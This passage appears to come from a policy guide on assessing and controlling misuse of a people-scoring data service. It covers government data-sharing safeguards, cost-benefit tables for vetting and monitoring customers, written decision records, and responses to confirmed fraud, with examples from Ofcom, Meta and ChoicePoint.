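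If the agency won't reveal its data sources, the service can ask to send a reviewer with a security clearance. If the agency refuses that too, the assessor should record that the service could not establish the legal basis. Treating secrecy as proof of legality would give the least scrutiny to the uses that courts are least likely to see. The service also needs a reliable way to delete data it should never have received. In the Medicaid case, the evidence federal officials offered for the deletion was a chat in which ICE staff appear to ask Palantir to delete the file.

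Appeals are difficult because someone who learns that officers are coming may move. The agency can still let anyone correct a wrong address or immigration record at any time, and it can disclose the score after an arrest or a stop. The service couldn't decide appeals itself because it lacks information about who has a right to remain in the country. But it can keep the source and date of every address so the agency can trace a mistake and correct it for everyone affected.

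Palantir says its software keeps an "indelible" log of everything users do. EFF points out that authoritarian governments have also kept thorough records of their abuses, so a log protects people only if someone independent reads it and can act on it. That reviewer could check a random sample rather than the whole log. As with the random review of misuse cases, a sample of 60 searches would probably reveal a common violation, but reliably finding one that occurs in only 1% of searches would take about 300. Neither sample would help if officers could enter "enforcement" as the reason for every search, so the reviewer also has to compare some searches with the case files.

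The events that permit withdrawal should be specific enough that the two sides can't easily dispute whether one has happened. A court ruling that the agency used the data unlawfully and a refusal to allow an audit would both qualify. Sworn testimony that contradicts the written purpose, like the ICE officer's account of choosing denser areas, should at least trigger a review within a fixed number of days. EFF would add complaints, leaks and press reports as triggers. Such reports are sensible reasons to investigate but weak reasons to end a contract at once, since some will be wrong.

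Disputes over such limits sometimes lead to a break between provider and customer. Microsoft withdrew services from an Israeli military unit in 2025, and in 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department clashed over terms, including those on analyzing bulk data about Americans. A provider that waits for a crisis to set its conditions has to negotiate them with a customer that already depends on the product, and any new restriction will look like a response to that government's politics.

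Withdrawal can also do harm, because officers might visit more wrong homes if the agency went back to older address lists. Suspending the area search but keeping the lookup of named people would avoid this, so the service should build the two features so that it can switch off one without the other. It should also decide in advance who can order the suspension. The rule against letting sales staff approve customers applies here too, since government contracts can be large. For example, Palantir's supplemental ICE agreement, which covers ELITE and some other tools, is worth $29.9 million.

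## Choosing controls: a worked assessment

When the likely harm is fraud, an assessor can compare the money victims would lose with the cost of each control. The calculation below does this for the fictional lead-scoring service. The figures about the service are illustrative, and a real assessor would replace them with the provider's own.

### The basic calculation

Suppose each of the service's 20 malicious customers scores 5,000 people a year, defrauds 2% of those people and takes $1,000 from each victim. The expected harm is then $2 million a year, or $100,000 for each malicious customer:

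$$20 \times 5{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 1{,}000 = 2{,}000{,}000$$

Vetting all 20,000 customers at about $30 each costs $600,000. If vetting stops half of the malicious customers, it prevents $1 million of harm. Monitoring then catches 75% of the remaining ten. If it catches them halfway through the year on average, it prevents half of the harm they would have done, or $375,000.

The results from Isak and Dressman imply that monitoring would produce about 720 flags. A reviewer who has to obtain a customer's letters and search outside records might need five hours for each flag. At $40 an hour, each review would cost $200, ten times as much as the half-hour review in the earlier estimate. Reviewing all the flags would cost about $144,000.

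| Step | Illustrative cost | Harm prevented | Harm left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | $0 | $0 | $2,000,000 |
| Vet every customer | $600,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Then monitor every account | $144,000 | $375,000 | $625,000 |

The two controls together cost $744,000 and prevent $1.375 million of harm, so the benefit exceeds the cost by $631,000.

### What each control adds

Vetting looks more valuable than monitoring partly because it comes first. Monitoring alone would catch 15 of the 20 malicious customers halfway through the year, preventing $750,000 of harm for about $146,000. Adding vetting would prevent another $625,000 for about $600,000, so vetting everyone barely pays for itself when monitoring is already in place. An assessor should calculate what each control adds to the others.

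Checking fewer customers can be much better value. The table compares four options. The group to check is the 2,000 customers who want the age and income data, and the last two columns differ in how many of the 20 malicious customers are in it.

| Controls | Illustrative cost | Harm left if all 20 want the data | Harm left if only 8 do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor everyone | $146,000 | $1,250,000 | $1,250,000 |
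| Vet and monitor everyone | $744,000 | $625,000 | $625,000 |
| Vet and monitor the 2,000 | $76,000 | $625,000 | $1,450,000 |
| Vet the 2,000, monitor everyone | $204,000 | $625,000 | $1,000,000 |

Vetting the 2,000 and monitoring everyone is the safest choice for an assessor who doesn't know which column is right. Compared with vetting everyone, it saves $540,000 and allows at most $375,000 more harm. But the provider keeps the $540,000 while fraud victims bear the extra harm, so the assessor should show both amounts, not just the difference.

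Vetting also costs honest customers money. If it wrongly refuses 1% of them and each refused customer loses $1,000 of business, vetting everyone costs them about $200,000, while vetting only the 2,000 costs them about $20,000.

Published costs for checking customers vary widely because the checks differ. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, estimates in its *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation* (2026) that confirming an advertiser's email address or phone number costs about 4 or 5 pence, plus set-up and upkeep. Meta's internal documents put the cost of verifying an advertiser at $20 or more, according to a Reuters article republished by Carrier Management (2025). The example service's $30 also pays someone to search for complaints and read a sample letter. Fraudsters can receive a text message as easily as anyone else, so the cheapest check would probably stop far fewer than half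 of them.

UK regulation also favours concentrating the expensive checks. Ofcom's *Combatting mobile messaging scams* (2026) requires companies that carry bulk text messages for businesses to run basic checks on every sender and enhanced checks where a risk assessment finds a need.

### Changing the assumptions

Vetting everyone costs $600,000 and monitoring everyone about $144,000 in each row below. Each row after the first changes one assumption.

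| Assumption | Harm vetting prevents | Further harm monitoring prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $1,000,000 | $375,000 |
| 2 malicious customers, not 20 | $100,000 | $37,500 |
| Average loss of $109, not $1,000 | $109,000 | $41,000 |
| Monitoring catches 20% of those who pass vetting | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Half of the prevented harm moves to other services | $500,000 | $187,500 |

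If two customers are malicious, vetting everyone costs six times as much as the harm it prevents. The service should instead vet only customers who use sensitive fields or export large lists. Vetting the 2,000 who want age and income data would cost $60,000 and could still prevent $100,000 of harm.

Nobody knows how many malicious customers a real service has, but an assessor can calculate how many there must be for a control to pay for itself. Vetting prevents an average of $50,000 of harm per malicious customer, so vetting everyone breaks even at 12 malicious customers. Vetting only the 2,000 breaks even at just over one, provided the malicious customers are in that group. An assessor can more easily judge whether a service has more than one malicious customer than defend an estimate of 20.

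A loss of $1,000 per victim is plausible for online advertising fraud. Ofcom estimated from a survey that people who had lost money to a fraudulent ad lost an average of £1,137. About two thirds of them lost less than £100, while roughly one in ten lost £1,000 or more and accounted for over 80% of the money. The average may be much lower for prize letters. The $109 in the table is the average that one Epsilon client took from each person, and at that figure neither control pays for itself across all customers.

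Ofcom assumes that, besides losing money, a third of victims suffer lasting damage to their wellbeing, which it values at £3,221 each. Including this harm nearly doubles the total loss, and the same adjustment would cut the break-even number for vetting everyone from 12 to about 6. Ofcom also counts costs to businesses and public services, but some of those, such as police budgets, would not fall with each fraud prevented.

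**Attackers who evade both controls.** The calculation assumes that monitoring catches fraudsters who passed vetting as often as it catches other fraudsters. This is probably too optimistic, because someone who can set up a convincing front company may also know how to avoid suspicious patterns in an account. Monitoring everyone costs more than it saves if it catches fewer than about 29% of the fraudsters who passed vetting. The service could estimate this rate by asking outsiders to open fake accounts that pass vetting, then counting how many its monitoring flags.

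Vetting advertisers can reduce scam ads in one market but move some of the harm elsewhere. In Meta's tests, verifying advertisers cut scam ads by as much as 29% in markets that required it, such as Taiwan and Singapore, Carrier Management reports. Taiwan's government reported much larger falls, including 96% for investment scam ads, but it had also introduced AI scanning and a public reporting site, so verification can't account for the whole decline. Meta's system also showed the blocked ads more often in other countries, and an internal Meta document acknowledged that the harm would move too. If more than 40% of the harm that vetting prevents at the example service moved to competitors, vetting everyone would cost more than it saved.

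Even a regulator has to guess how well controls will work. Ofcom assumes that its proposals would reduce harm from fraudulent ads by 10% to 30%, which gives a benefit of £70 million to £240 million a year.

### Whose losses count

The example service would bear none of the $2 million in expected harm, so a provider that counted only its own costs would spend nothing on controls unless it expected fines, lawsuits or lost customers.

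Meta reasoned this way in its documents, comparing the cost of stronger enforcement with the likely penalties, according to the Reuters articles published by The Pulitzer Prizes. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, while the scam ads that carried the most legal risk earned it $3.5 billion every six months. Verifying all advertisers would have cost about $2 billion and perhaps 4.8% of revenue. Meta's spokesman denied that the company's policy was to act only when forced, and called verification "not a silver bullet".

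Taiwan threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profits there, and Meta complied. An assessor should count victims' losses in full, whether or not the provider would have to pay for them.

### Severe physical harm

Suppose the assessor estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a customer uses the service to find and kill someone, and values a life at $10 million. The expected harm is $10,000 a year, so a control costing $60,000 doesn't seem worth buying. If the estimate is 1 in 50, the expected harm is $200,000 and the same control seems well worth its cost. Such killings are too rare for the assessor to tell from a provider's records which estimate is more accurate.

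The other problem is that the sum lets cheaper marketing offset a death, and better data wouldn't fix that. The person killed gets none of the savings, and no later payment can compensate them.

A provider can instead set a limit on the risk it will accept before it considers costs. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to an imaginary AI assistant. The developer estimates how much risk the assistant would add with its safeguards in place, and doesn't release it if the added risk exceeds the limit. After release, hired testers keep trying to defeat the safeguards, and the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access before the estimated added risk passes the limit.

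Somebody still has to choose the limit, and the estimate depends partly on expert judgement. A scoring service with no data on killings could use a simple rule, such as that no customer may export a ranking of people by politics, religion or attendance at protests until a named reviewer has approved the use. Trade unions and campaign groups would have to wait for approval. The service would then consider cost only when choosing among controls that satisfy the rule.

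### The written record

The assessor should write down the decision so that someone who wasn't involved can check it. For the example service, the record might contain these entries.

| Entry | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Misuse cases considered | Prize fraud, a search for protesters, finding one person, and the cases set aside, with reasons |
| Evidence | The source of every figure and its main weakness |
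| Controls | Vet the 2,000 customers who want added data, monitor every account, require approval for political and religious rankings |
| Remaining risk | $625,000 to $1 million of fraud a year, with severe physical harm listed separately |
| Accepted by | A named executive outside sales, the date, and any written objections |
| Next review | Within 12 months, or sooner if the service changes |

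The evidence entry should state that the number of malicious customers is a guess and that the false-alarm rate comes from tests on language models. Clymer and colleagues arrange their argument as a tree, in which each claim depends on narrower claims that evidence can support. For example, the claim that monitoring prevents $375,000 of harm depends on the claims that it catches 75% of the remaining attackers, that it does so by midyear on average, and that closing an account ends the harm. If one of these is false, a reader can see which part of the decision to reconsider.

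Government assessments offer a model for the signature. In the UK government's *Online Advertising Programme Impact Assessment* (2022), a named chief economist signed a statement that the document gave "a reasonable view" of the likely costs and benefits. By signing, the economist vouched for the analysis. The example service also needs a signature from the executive who accepts the remaining harm, because an analyst can calculate $625,000 correctly without having the authority to accept it.

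### When to reassess

Some changes can make the record out of date overnight.

| Change | What it could alter |
|---|---|
| New data about people | The share of people a fraudster can defraud, and which severe harms are possible |
| A new export route | How much the provider can observe, and how early it catches misuse |
| A connection to an automated agent | The number of people one attacker can reach |
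| A change of owner | Whether earlier vetting still applies, and who can overrule a refusal |

An automated agent is an AI system that can carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one. If an agent scored people, wrote to them and handled their replies, one fraudster might reach 50,000 people instead of 5,000. At the same success rate, the expected harm would rise from $2 million to $20 million. The service should calculate this increase before it turns on the connection.

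The scoring service should vet a customer again after it changes owners, because a fraudster can buy a small company that passed vetting years ago. A sale of the scoring service itself also creates risks, since the new owner may pool the service's data with another company's or put sales staff in charge of approvals.

The provider can respond only to changes it knows about. Ofcom's messaging rules require companies to make sure that business senders promptly report changes to their business. Its advertising proposals would have platforms repeat their checks when an account changes and review their policy at least once a year.

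The annual review can also replace some guesses with the service's own results. Suppose monitoring and review together catch 60% of the malicious customers who pass vetting, and reviewers confirm six cases in a year. The best estimate is that about ten passed vetting. If reviewers confirm only one, the original figure of 20 was probably too high, or the monitoring is worse than the assessor thought. Test accounts would help show which.

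The service should also re-examine a random sample of refusals to measure its mistakes, since honest businesses that fail vetting may just go elsewhere without complaining. Ofcom similarly tells messaging companies not to rely mainly on complaints to find messages they have blocked wrongly, because many senders never learn of the block.

### Responding to confirmed misuse

Once reviewers confirm fraud, the service should stop the account's exports, disconnect its email and phone tools, and preserve the logs. It should then look for other accounts with the same owner or bank details, report the case to the police and the banks involved, and refit any shared model without the fraudster's records.

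Speed matters most when several companies have handled the fraudster's messages. In these cases, Ofcom's rules give messaging companies five working days to identify the business responsible and act to prevent more scam messages.

Closing the account doesn't take back a list the fraudster has already downloaded. If the fraudster keeps writing to people on it, monitoring will prevent much less than $375,000 of harm. The service therefore has to warn the people on the list.

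ChoicePoint, a large American data broker, was slow to do this. It first detected possible fraud in October 2004, in several small business accounts around Los Angeles. In a statement quoted by Insurance Journal (2005), the company said the fraudsters had used stolen identities to pass its customer checks. ChoicePoint sent about 35,000 letters in February 2005 and another 110,000 later, according to ABC News' *ChoicePoint Fraud Illustrates Identity Threat*.

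The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, put the number of people affected at more than 163,000. The first letters, sent four months after the discovery, therefore went to only about a fifth of them. The FTC also counted at least 800 cases of identity theft. ChoicePoint paid a $10 million penalty and $5 million to compensate consumers. In December 2006, over two years after ChoicePoint first noticed the fraud, PropertyCasualty360's *1400 may be hurt in ChoicePoint data breach* (2006) reported that the FTC had sent claim forms to more than 1,400 people.

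Warnings are cheap by comparison. At 50 cents a letter, writing to all 5,000 people on one fraudster's list would cost $2,500. If the service closed the account halfway through the year, about 50 people on the list might still lose $1,000 each. Preventing three of those losses would save more than the letters cost.

The letter should name the business that may have contacted the person, describe the data the business had and explain how to report a loss. It shouldn't ask for money or personal details, since fraudsters send fake warnings too. People should be able to check that the letter is real by calling a phone number they can find independently.

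The service can write to these people only if it still has their addresses. If it deletes uploads after three months to protect privacy, it can't send a warning in July to someone a fraudster scored in January. One compromise is to keep names and addresses for a year in a separate encrypted file, which staff can open only after confirming misuse.

A letter can also endanger its recipient. A security service may read a dissident's mail, and a stalker may live with the victim. In such cases the provider should first ask a human rights group or a victim support organisation how to reach the person safely.
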